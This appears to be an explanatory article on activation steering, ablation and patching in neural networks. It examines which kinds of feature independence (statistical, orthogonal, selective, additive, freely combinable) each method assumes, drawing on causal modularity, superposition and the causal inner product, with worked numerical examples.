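# Whether editing neural network activations assumes independent, separable features

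## How activation steering and activation patching work

Activation steering and activation patching are two ways of editing a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations, usually to shift the network's behaviour, for example towards refusing requests or away from flattery. In patching, the researcher replaces some activations with the values they had when the network ran on a different input, usually to find out which part of the network carries which information. Both techniques come from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Neither changes the network's weights, and the edit lasts only for that run.

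When a model starts refusing after someone adds a "refusal" vector, the usual interpretation is that the vector changed how strongly the model represents refusal and left the topic, the language and everything else as they were. This assumes that properties inside a network can be changed separately. Whether they can is disputed, and the answer depends on what exactly one expects to be separable.

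### Activations, the residual stream and logits

Most of the experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token position. It changes with the input, while the network's weights stay the same.

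*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer as layers that pass information through a shared channel, the residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Attention layers carry information between token positions, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position on its own. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

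Because the stream is a sum, a vector that a researcher adds midway through the network reaches later layers in the same way as one added by a layer. It stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, would leave the model's behaviour exactly the same. So there is little reason to expect the 417th number in the stream to mean anything by itself. If the stream has meaningful units, they are more likely to be directions.

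### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input or intended output that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French or the answer being a refusal. It may or may not match a concept, which is a property that people name and label. Under the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent features as directions in the space of activations. If v is a vector of length one pointing in a feature's direction and x is an activation, the dot product v·x (the sum of the products of their matching entries) gives the amount of the feature in x. Some features may take up several directions, which together span a subspace.

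This is a hypothesis, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version, in which some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all are. Steering a single concept requires only that this concept be one of the linear ones. Some concepts are not linear, such as days of the week, which models arrange in a circle, and numbers, which they arrange in a helix. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) discusses experiments on both and notes that adding a straight vector has less clear effects in such cases. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) stresses that even where the hypothesis holds, not every concept has its own direction at right angles to all the others, partly because of superposition,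 the storage of more features than the activation has dimensions.

Much of the evidence for linear features comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a concept from an activation. Very simple probes often succeed, but their success shows only that the information is present. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make the standard objection that a probe can succeed on a representation that plays no causal role in what the model does. To test for a causal role, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes.

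### Steering

The most common steering method starts with contrast pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in the property of interest. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) used a single pair, such as a prompt expressing love and another expressing hate. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used hundreds of pairs built from multiple-choice questions. One question is whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but they end in different letters, one for the behaviour under study and the other for its opposite.

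The researcher runs the model on both prompts of every pair, records the activation at one chosen layer at the position of the answer letter, subtracts, and averages over the pairs:

v = average of (activation on the positive prompt − activation on the negative prompt)

The result is the steering vector. (It need not have length one, unlike the v in the dot product above.) At run time, the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activation x at the same layer:

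x → x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering vector, and a negative α reverses its direction. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

Averaging the differences between paired activations is meant to isolate the target feature. Whatever the two prompts share, such as the subject and wording of the question, should contribute equally to both activations and cancel in the subtraction, leaving only the target. This works only to the extent that the pairs differ, on average, in nothing else. The multiple-choice format introduces another difference, because the two prompts of a pair always end in different letters, and Panickssery and colleagues found that they could always separate the activations by letter. The letter difference averages out only if the target behaviour is option A about as often as option B. Any other property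 that tends to accompany the behaviour in the pairs will also end up in v.

The vectors affect some behaviors more than others. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the average probability of the corrigible answer (the one that accepts correction or modification) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. The average for sycophancy barely changed, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector that should have raised it. Larger multipliers made the model's free-form text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept to a limited range. Any sufficiently large push disturbs a network, so a careful experiment also needs a comparison with pushes in arbitrary directions. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

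### Setting a feature in a sparse autoencoder, and ablation

Contrast pairs require the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a separate model, trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f is a number, zero or greater, that measures how active that feature is on the current input. Training rewards the SAE for an accurate sum and penalises it for using many terms. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the sums accounted for at least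 65% of the variance in the activations.

To set feature i to a chosen value c, the researcher replaces its current value:

x → x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

In theory, every other term of the sum stays the same, as does the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. The best-known example is a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When this feature was set to ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. A simpler variant adds a fixed amount along dᵢ, regardless of the feature's current value. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested this variant on 29 features and found the same usable range of strengths for all of them, from −5 to 5 on its scale. Outside that range, accuracy on a general-knowledge test dropped sharply.

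Ablation is the removal of part of an activation to see what the network can no longer do, much as a neurologist infers the function of a brain region from what patients lose when it is damaged. Researchers replace a component's activation with zeros, with its average over many inputs, with noise, or with its value on some other input. They can also remove a single direction. For a direction r of length one, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

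x → x − (x·r)r

which measures how much of r the activation contains and subtracts exactly that amount. If the model stops refusing, it presumably needed something along r in order to refuse. What part r plays in the computation remains open, since an ablation tests whether the network uses something and gives little information about how.

### Patching

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain patching with two landmarks. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find out where in the network the location comes from, one proceeds as follows:

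1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence (call it A).
2. Store the activation of one component, which might be the output of an attention head, the inside of an MLP layer or the whole residual stream at some layer.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum sentence (B), but replace that component's activation with the stored one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. Often the answer stays the same but the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", so experimenters tend to report the size of the shift. Activation patching is also called an interchange intervention.

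Patching a whole component transfers everything the component held about sentence A. Along with the city, that could include the fact that the landmark is a tower, or that it is made of iron. Subspace patching is the attempt to be more exact: it replaces only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace. In the simplest case the subspace is one direction v of length one, and the patched activation is

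act_B + (v·act_A − v·act_B)v

The bracket is the difference between the two runs in the amount of v, and adding that much v to act_B brings it to the level of run A. Take activations of only two numbers, with act_A = (5, 1), act_B = (2, 7) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v·act_A is 3.8 and v·act_B is 6.8, so the patch adds −3 times v and gives (0.2, 4.6). Both numbers have changed. Measured along v, the new activation matches run A, and measured at right angles to v it is still exactly what it was in run B. (With zero in place of v·act_A, the same formula is the ablation of v. Steering differs from both in that it adds a fixed amount, however much of v is already there.)

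The effect of a patch can depend on which direction in activation space is patched. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* with a tiny network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1. The network rotates the inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, and outputs "true" when these add up to more than 1.8. On the input (0, 1) it correctly outputs "false". Replacing the first hidden value with the one from a run on (1, 1) is meant to have the same effect as changing the first input from 0 to 1, which would make the output "true". But each hidden value mixes both inputs, so the sum reaches only about 1.54 and the output stays "false". Undoing the rotation, replacing the first coordinate with the one from the (1, 1) run, and then rotating back makes the output "true".

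Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. The researcher specifies a simple algorithm that the network might be implementing, and gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) tunes the rotation until swapping the chosen coordinates gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, Geiger and colleagues found a rotation that scored 100%. The search assumes a strong form of separateness. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotated activation as a set of subspaces at right angles to each other, one for each variable of the algorithm, plus a leftover subspace that does not affect behaviour.

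### Null space

That leftover corresponds to the null space in linear algebra, which is the set of directions along which changing the activation doesn't change the computation's output. Suppose the next step takes two numbers and subtracts the second from the first. It returns 3 for both (5, 2) and (9, 6). Adding the same amount to both numbers never changes the result, so the null space of this step is the direction (1, 1).

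Null spaces in neural networks can be very large. An MLP layer typically has four times as many hidden dimensions as the residual stream, and a single matrix maps its hidden activations back to the residual stream, so that matrix's null space makes up at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions. Patching only along a direction in this null space changes nothing downstream. The activation along that direction may still differ considerably between the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences. If it does, a probe could read the city from it, which matters in the dispute over subspace patching. In the residual stream, a direction that one layer ignores can still affect the output, because later layers also receive it.

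### Control and explanation

People edit activations either to control a model or to understand how it works. A developer who wants a model to flatter less needs the edit to reduce flattery while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour acceptable. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that steering belongs with fine-tuning and prompting as a way of adapting a model. Its argument does not require the linear representation hypothesis to hold everywhere, only that approximate linear structure is stable and common enough for edits to have predictable results. A researcher who wants to know how the model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris has a harder task, because the edited direction must encode the city when the model runs without edits, and the later layers must depend on that direction.

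Being able to explain a model's behavior brings some control over it, but being able to control the behavior does not mean being able to explain it. Geiger and colleagues give a reason in *Causal Abstraction*. If part of an activation has the same value on every input, patching it has no effect, because the value copied in equals the value already there. Steering it might still change the output dramatically, which a developer could find useful. But because the value never varies in normal operation, it cannot explain why the model answers one question differently from another. Control and explanation also require different degrees of separation between features. A steering vector that mixes flattery with a little cheerfulness may serve a developer well, but a researcher would be wrong to report it as the model's flattery feature.

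## Five meanings of independence, and which method relies on which

The edit itself requires no assumption about features. A researcher can add any vector to any activation, meaningful or not, and the network will compute an output from the result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a network as a deterministic causal model, in which a fixed rule, called a mechanism, computes each variable from earlier ones. Setting a neuron to zero, or patching in an activation from another run, overrides such a rule. The input and the edit then determine every downstream value.

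Assumptions come in when someone interprets the output. The usual reasoning, given in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is that if a feature is a cause, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. Inferring a feature's role from a change in behaviour is riskier, since the vector used for the edit may also have activated a correlated feature. Calling something a feature doesn't rule this out because, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out, interpretability researchers use the word without committing to separate underlying factors in the data. A counterfactual question ("what would the output have been if this variable had been different?") holds external factors fixed. For a network, that means the input, so the other features can still change.

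Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, observe that researchers usually evaluate features one at a time, under "implicit independence assumptions". Independence can mean at least five things:

| Relation | What it means for two features a and b |
|---|---|
| Statistical independence | In the data, the value of a gives no information about the value of b: P(a, b) = P(a)P(b) |
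| Orthogonal directions | The directions of a and b are at right angles: their dot product is zero |
| Selectivity | Editing a changes the concept that a stands for and leaves other concepts alone |
| Additivity | The effect of editing both equals the effect of editing a plus the effect of editing b |
| Free combination | Every value of a occurs with every value of b in activations that the network produces by itself |

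Only selectivity and additivity concern what happens after an edit. The other three describe the data, the geometry of the activations, and the range of activations that real inputs produce.

### How the five come apart

Suppose that a network has two internal features, a and b, and that later layers use them to set two properties of the output:

sentiment = 2a + b

tense = a + 2b

Raising a by 1 raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1. Raising b by 1 does the reverse. Raising both adds 3 to each property, exactly the sum of the separate effects, so the edits are additive. Neither is selective. Mueller and colleagues score selectivity as the size of the change in the target concept divided by the total size of the changes in other concepts, which comes to 2 here and would be infinite for a perfectly selective edit. (Their name for additivity is disjointness, and in the sparse autoencoders they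 tested it was almost perfect while selectivity was mostly low.)

A product gives the opposite result. Let y = a(1 + b) and z = b, and start from a = b = 0. Setting a to 1 raises y to 1 and leaves z unchanged, while setting b to 1 raises z to 1 and leaves y unchanged. Each edit is therefore perfectly selective from this starting point. But setting both to 1 raises y to 2, although their separate effects on y sum to 1.

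Someone who tested only b would conclude that it doesn't affect y, which is true as long as a is 0. But from a = 3 and b = 0, raising b by 1 adds 3 to y, while raising a by 1 adds only 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that when causes combine non-linearly, the effect of one depends on the values of the others, so any statement of its size has to specify those values. In a language model, the prompt determines many of them.

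Whether effects add up also depends on the unit used to measure them. Suppose an output has a probability of 50%, and two edits each raise its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), by 2. Either edit alone brings the probability to 88%, and both together bring it to 98%. The effects add up in log-odds but not in probability, where two gains of 38 percentage points produce a joint gain of only 48. Mueller and colleagues measure log-odds for this reason.

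Features can be orthogonal without being selective, or the reverse. In the sentiment and tense example, a and b could be the activation's two coordinates, which are at right angles, and later layers would still use each of them for both sentiment and tense. If a instead has the direction (1, 0) and b has the direction (0.6, 0.8), the two overlap, but later layers can still respond to them selectively. A layer that computes x₁ − 0.75x₂ responds only to a, because a step along b changes the result by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A layer that computes 1.25x₂ responds only to b. The causal inner product is an attempt to redefine right angles so that they track which concepts can vary separately. Mueller and colleagues suggest that methods that push features towards orthogonality may not recover independent mechanisms.

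A hypothetical network that reads dates illustrates free combination. It stores the day along one direction and the month along another, at right angles. No valid date pairs "31" with "February", but an edit can produce that pair by moving the month forward by one in the activation for 31 January. The network will still compute an output, but one that nothing in its training determined.

Day and month are also very nearly independent statistically, so near-independence does not guarantee that features combine freely. Exact independence does, provided that each value occurs at all. Features can also combine freely when they are strongly correlated. If 49% of texts have both of two features, 49% have neither, 1% have only the first and 1% have only the second, the correlation is 0.96, yet all four combinations occur. The few texts with only one feature may be enough to tell the two apart. According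 to Mueller and colleagues, a couple of examples in which two concepts do not vary together are enough, in theory, to recover a separate representation of each.

### Modularity

The idea of changing one thing and leaving the rest intact has a precise form in causal inference, where it goes by the name of modularity. The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents a causal system as a list of equations, one mechanism per variable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, an intervention on X removes the equation for X, puts "X = x" in its place and keeps every other equation. Other variables may still change, but only as effects of X. In the notation of Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, the probability of a complete state of the system is a product with one factor per variable, and intervening on xᵢ replaces a single factor:

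P(x₁, …, x_N after the intervention) = P̃(xᵢ) × product over all other j of P(xⱼ | causes of xⱼ)

Turning on a garden hose makes the ground wet, but it doesn't affect the way in which rain makes the ground wet.

Lange and Kording distinguish this from statistical independence between mechanisms, where learning about one gives no information about another. Someone who enters a dark room and finds an unfamiliar push button will guess that it works the lights, because toggle switches do. Knowing about switches helps them predict what the button does, even though rewiring the button would not change any switch.

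Neural networks are perfectly modular at the level of single numbers. A researcher can overwrite one number and the rest of the program runs as written. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, contrasts this with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure and set so exactly. But the interesting features of a neural network are spread over many numbers, and different features share the same ones. The paper notes that an arbitrary edit to such a system is not guaranteed to isolate a natural component.

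They therefore identify classes of edits that act like setting variables. Edits to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second edit to the same variable must overwrite the first. Their example is changing the digits of a number. Setting the tens digit of 472 to 1 gives 412, and each digit can be treated as a separate variable even if the computer stores a single number. Setting an activation's coordinates along orthogonal directions meets both conditions. Adding a steering vector fails the second, because adding it twice moves the activation twice as far.

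However, the conditions are easy to meet. Geiger and colleagues prove that any one-to-one redescription of the network's state yields variables that can be set this way. A random rotation of the activation is one such redescription, so its coordinates would fully meet the conditions even though nobody could interpret them. Whether a coordinate corresponds to a concept has to be tested empirically. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) tests this the same way distributed alignment search does, by comparing the effects of swaps in the network with the predictions of a simple algorithm.

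Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that there can be causality without modularity, and names Pearl and the philosophers James Woodward and Daniel Hausman among those who hold that all causal systems are modular. Lange and Kording report the related criticism that people usefully divide many real systems into parts that no physically possible intervention could target one at a time. If that applies to features in networks, a feature could be among the causes of a refusal even though every edit that changes it also changes something else. Those side effects would then weaken the edit as evidence without settling whether the feature is a cause.

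### Interventions that move several things at once

Woodward's account of an ideal intervention shows what such an edit gets wrong. As Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, summarises it, an ideal intervention on X with respect to an outcome Y has to meet three conditions:

1. It takes over X completely, so that the usual causes of X no longer influence it.
2. It affects Y only by way of X.
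3. It is statistically independent of any other cause that reaches Y without going through X.

The placebo effect violates the second condition. Patients take an inactive pill and recover because they expect to, but the experimenter credits the drug. Similarly, in a steering experiment, a vector intended for honesty might also make the text more formal. If the grader tends to rate formal text as honest, the measured effect may come entirely from the formality.

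A different problem arises when X is a mixture. Spirtes and Scheines give an invented example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. With a medium total, the probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is high and HDL is low, but 0.1 if LDL is low and HDL is high. In the population as a whole it is about 0.48. So bringing total cholesterol to "medium" can raise the risk or lower it, and specifying the target more exactly doesn't settle which. A randomised trial would produce a single number, and its data would not show that the number depended on which diet or drug the doctors used.

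Spirtes and Scheines then change the example so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Both ways of reaching a medium total now give a risk of 0.3. A second illness depends only on HDL, and its probability is still 0.2 or 0.9, depending on how the medium total is reached. The same manipulation therefore has a definite effect on heart disease but an indefinite effect on the second illness.

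Steering vectors can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that "positivity" in some model is the sum of two features, praise for the reader and optimism about the future. Two teams could build vectors that raise a positivity probe by the same amount, one mostly through praise and the other mostly through optimism. The two steered models might then review a weak business plan quite differently, even though neither team made a mistake. Holding one part constant doesn't solve the problem because, as Dong points out, an experiment on total cholesterol with HDL held constant is just an experiment on LDL. When the ambiguity is too large to accept, the researcher has to drop the mixed variable and study its parts.

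### What each interpretation needs

Contrast pairs need the target concept to be statistically independent of other concepts only within the chosen prompts, which the researcher can balance to achieve this. The concepts can be strongly correlated elsewhere. Distributed alignment search builds orthogonality into its method.

Producing X-like behaviour by adding a vector is evidence that the vector is the model's representation of concept X only if the edit is selective. Otherwise, the behaviour might come from something else the vector changed. Edits are sometimes selective. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network trained to classify inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. Moving its activations along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard labels and left the easy ones unchanged, unless the push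 was extremely large. But that network was trained on only those two features. In a language model, a selectivity test can cover only the concepts somebody thought to measure.

Even a selective vector supports only a limited conclusion. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if adding a direction produces a behaviour, the direction can be sufficient for the behaviour in that context, but the edit may have bypassed the earlier computation that normally creates the feature.

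Patching components one at a time and ranking them by the size of the effect relies on additivity. If effects add up, a component's score doesn't depend on what the other components are doing, and the scores sum to the effect of patching them all. Otherwise, the ranking can change with the baseline. Take y = a(1 + b). Starting from a = 0 and b = 0, raising a by one adds 1 to y and raising b by one adds nothing, so a researcher who discards low scorers would drop b. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, raising a by one still adds 1, but raising b by one adds 3. Testing a pair for an interaction takes only one more run, with both components patched, but 100 components make 4,950 pairs, and even testing every pair can miss an interaction among three components.

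Selectivity matters less for this purpose. A component that affects several concepts can still have a well-defined share in one of them.

Subspace patching depends on free combination. In the landmark example, the patched activation has the city from the Eiffel Tower run and everything else from the Colosseum run, and the researcher takes the output as the network's answer to an input that differed only in the city. This is safe for something like digits, where every combination is a number. It is unsafe for something like dates. Perhaps a story in which the Colosseum stands in Paris would lead the network to produce such an activation by itself, and perhaps not. Formal causal theory gives no warning here, since Spirtes and Scheines explicitly allow manipulations to values that have zero probability in the population. They can do so because their theory takes for granted that the other mechanisms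 keep working as before. In a network the weights do stay the same, but what they compute from an activation unlike any natural one may have little to do with their usual role. (To call the subspace "the city subspace", one needs selectivity too.)

Steering for control requires much less, only that the developer can accept the side effects. Dong defends this attitude for the sciences in general, arguing that coarse variables are often easier to measure and apply to more cases, so one can keep using an ambiguous variable while the ambiguity stays within reasonable limits. In one of his examples, biodiversity alone does not determine how stable an ecosystem is, because the interactions between species also matter, but raising biodiversity may still be a workable way to raise stability among ecosystems with similar interactions. By the same reasoning, a developer who tests a vector on customer-service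 conversations has grounds to use it there, but weaker grounds to use it on legal advice.

Mueller and colleagues would limit this tolerance. They regard selectivity as an upper limit on how far anyone can trust steering to work the same way in new contexts, and deployed models are constantly used in new contexts. Additivity helps a developer somewhat even when selectivity is poor. If effects add up, the side effects of using two vectors together are the sum of their separately measured side effects, so the developer can predict them without testing the combination.

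## How overlapping feature directions spread the effect of an edit

If the directions of two features are not at right angles, pushing an activation along one also moves it partly along the other, so geometry alone can keep an edit from being selective. Whether the push then changes anything else in the output depends on what later layers compute from the edited activation.

### The basic calculation

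Suppose that a later layer measures feature i by taking the dot product of the activation x with some vector rᵢ. The number rᵢ·x is the feature's read-out, and rᵢ is its read-out vector. A researcher now adds αdⱼ, a multiple of the direction of feature j. The read-out of feature i becomes

rᵢ·(x + αdⱼ) = rᵢ·x + α(rᵢ·dⱼ)

so it moves by α(rᵢ·dⱼ), whatever the activation was before. When i and j are the same feature, this is the intended effect. For any other feature it is a side effect, and it is zero only if rᵢ is at right angles to dⱼ.

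In the simplest case, each read-out vector is the same as the feature's direction. Take two directions of length one, 60 degrees apart: d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (1/2, √3/2). Adding d₁ moves the first read-out by 1 and the second by 0.5. But a different edit, w = (1, −1/√3), moves only the first:

d₁·w = 1

d₂·w = 1/2 − (√3/2)(1/√3) = 0

This w points 30 degrees away from d₁, on the far side from d₂. So the vector that represents a feature inside the network can differ from the vector that changes only that feature. When they differ, adding the first causes side effects that adding the second would avoid.

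The selective edit is also 15% longer than d₁ here. For two directions at an angle θ, its length is 1/sin θ times that of d₁, so it would be almost six times as long if the directions were 10 degrees apart. A longer edit also has more effect on any other feature it overlaps with.

### When no selective edit exists

Even this remedy fails for three directions spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane. Let d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−1/2, √3/2) and d₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2). Because these vectors sum to zero, the changes any edit makes to the three read-outs must also sum to zero, so no edit can change just one of them.

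Adding 2d₁, for example, raises the first read-out by 2 and lowers each of the others by 1. Networks often pass such numbers through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and this can hide the damage. What the edit does to the read-outs after the ReLU depends on which features were present:

| Starting activation | Read-outs before the edit | Read-outs after adding 2d₁ |
|---|---|---|
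| Zero (no feature present) | 0, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| d₂ (only the second feature) | 0, 1, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 |
| 2d₂ + 2d₃ (second and third features) | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The edit looks perfectly selective from the first starting point, but from the second it erases a feature that was present. From the third, it erases two features and fails to switch on the one it was meant for. A researcher who tested the edit only on prompts that lacked the other two features would never see a problem.

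An edit that changes only read-out i must be orthogonal to every other read-out vector but not to rᵢ. Such an edit exists exactly when rᵢ is not a weighted sum of the other read-out vectors. For every feature to have one, the read-out vectors must be linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the rest. An m-dimensional space can contain at most m linearly independent vectors, so if a network has more features than dimensions, some features' read-outs cannot be changed without changing others.

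### The size of the overlaps

Directions 60 degrees apart overlap a lot by the standards of a language model. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√m in magnitude. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, so moving an activation by α along one direction changes the read-out along the other by about 1.6% of α.

However, the activation may hold very many other features. If it holds 65,536 of them in random directions, sixteen for every dimension, the squares of the unintended changes add up to about 16α², and the square root of that sum is about 4α. By this measure, the combined side effects are four times as large as the intended effect, though each one is tiny. This matters when a later computation uses many read-outs at once. For example, a computation that added up all 65,536 read-outs with random plus and minus signs would be off by about 4α.

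Arranging the feature directions more carefully would hardly reduce their overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of squared overlaps among n unit-length directions in m dimensions. For 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, this bound averages 15 per feature, and the square root of 15 is about 3.9.

Most of those features are absent from any given text. In the largest dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. For 300 features, the same calculation gives only about 0.27α. Which figure is more relevant depends on whether small changes in absent features affect the output.

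### Superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Olah and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list using a ReLU. When each feature was rarely present, the networks often gave several features overlapping directions instead of discarding some of them. This is called superposition, and it lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. The arrangements included opposite pairs, pentagons and the triangle described above.

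Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, in which two features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0, the same as when neither is. If p is 5%, that happens on one input in 400. A network that stored only the first feature would be wrong on one input in 20.

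The two features can share a dimension with little interference because they rarely occur together, but steering can make one of them present on every input. Suppose a researcher adds 1 to h on every input to switch on the first feature. Wherever the second feature is present, h goes from −1 to 0 and both features seem to be absent. This collision now happens on one input in 20.

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things even without superposition. This happens when the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons, as in the small network that computed a logical AND. A researcher can then still edit one feature without changing the other. Whether large language models use superposition is also less certain than the term's frequent use suggests. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim,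 2026) describes the evidence as indirect and coming mainly from the success of sparse autoencoders in finding interpretable directions.

### Features that occur together

Random directions are a reasonable model for unrelated features, but real features are often related. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network of the same kind on Wikipedia text. The network had to compress and then reconstruct a list recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage.

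The network gave overlapping directions to words that often appear in the same passages, such as "December" and "Christmas", so the presence of one helped to reconstruct the other. The months' directions formed a circle, with seasonal words next to the months they usually accompany. When all twelve months were present, their contributions to "Christmas" cancelled out.

This kind of overlap was strongest under heavy compression. With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by subject. With 800, the clusters were weaker, but they came back when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues attribute this to the smaller weights needed when correlated features share directions. The squares of those weights add up to only about the number of dimensions, while keeping features apart and filtering out the interference takes weights whose squares add up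 to roughly the number of features. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the sums are about 1,000 with sharing and 10,000 without it.

The largest overlaps may therefore be between the features that are already hardest to tell apart. Raising "December" also raises "Christmas", which is a good guess in ordinary text but an error in a passage about a December tax deadline. Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap becomes less helpful when the correlations in an input differ from those in the training data, and an edit can easily create such a mismatch. Their network is far simpler than a language model, although researchers have found similar clusters and circles in language models.

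### Choosing an edit that leaves other concepts alone

The 60-degree example suggests that one should look for the equivalent of w and add that instead of the feature's own direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, do this for the last step of a language model, where the read-outs are known. If λ is the final activation and γ(y) is the vector that the model holds for the word y, the logit of y is λ·γ(y). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then

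λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

so the difference between the two word vectors is a read-out vector for the concept male→female.

They define two concepts as causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. Male→female and English→French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. English→French and English→Russian are not, because the same word cannot change into both languages. (This resembles free combination, but it concerns possible outputs, not activations.) Write γ_W for the read-out vector of concept W. The edit for W is then a vector λ_W that satisfies

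λ_W·γ_W > 0, and λ_W·γ_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is causally separable from W

Park and colleagues prove that adding any multiple of this vector changes the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". The vector w in the 60-degree example is of this kind.

Finding λ_W directly would require the read-outs of a huge number of other concepts. To get around this, they assume that if one draws a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is uncorrelated with its value for any separable concept. Knowing that a word is French, for instance, tells one almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive a family of possible solutions, and they use the simplest one:

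λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The causal inner product of two vectors u and v is uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v, and if the assumption holds, it is zero for separable concepts. Ordinary right angles have no special meaning at this step, because one can stretch all the word vectors in some direction and shrink the activations to compensate, which changes the angles but leaves every probability the same.

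The formula makes sense even without the assumption. It gives the edit that raises the read-out of W by a given amount while changing the logits of the whole vocabulary least, as measured by the variance of the changes across words.

Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, including verb forms, languages and capitalisation. For every concept except thing→part, the differences between paired words pointed in roughly the same direction. Most pairs of concepts were close to orthogonal under the causal inner product, but some overlap remained among the verb concepts and among the languages. They also edited the final activation for the prompt "Long live the". The male→female edit raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting those of "King" over "king". At the highest strength, the five most probable next words were "queen", "Queen", "lady",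 "woman" and "women".

Near-orthogonality turned out to be weak evidence, though. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites later work showing that random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in a space with so many dimensions. The formula also rescales vectors by the covariance matrix, a step called whitening, which can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even without causal separability. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same orthogonality appears almost everywhere, including where it should not.

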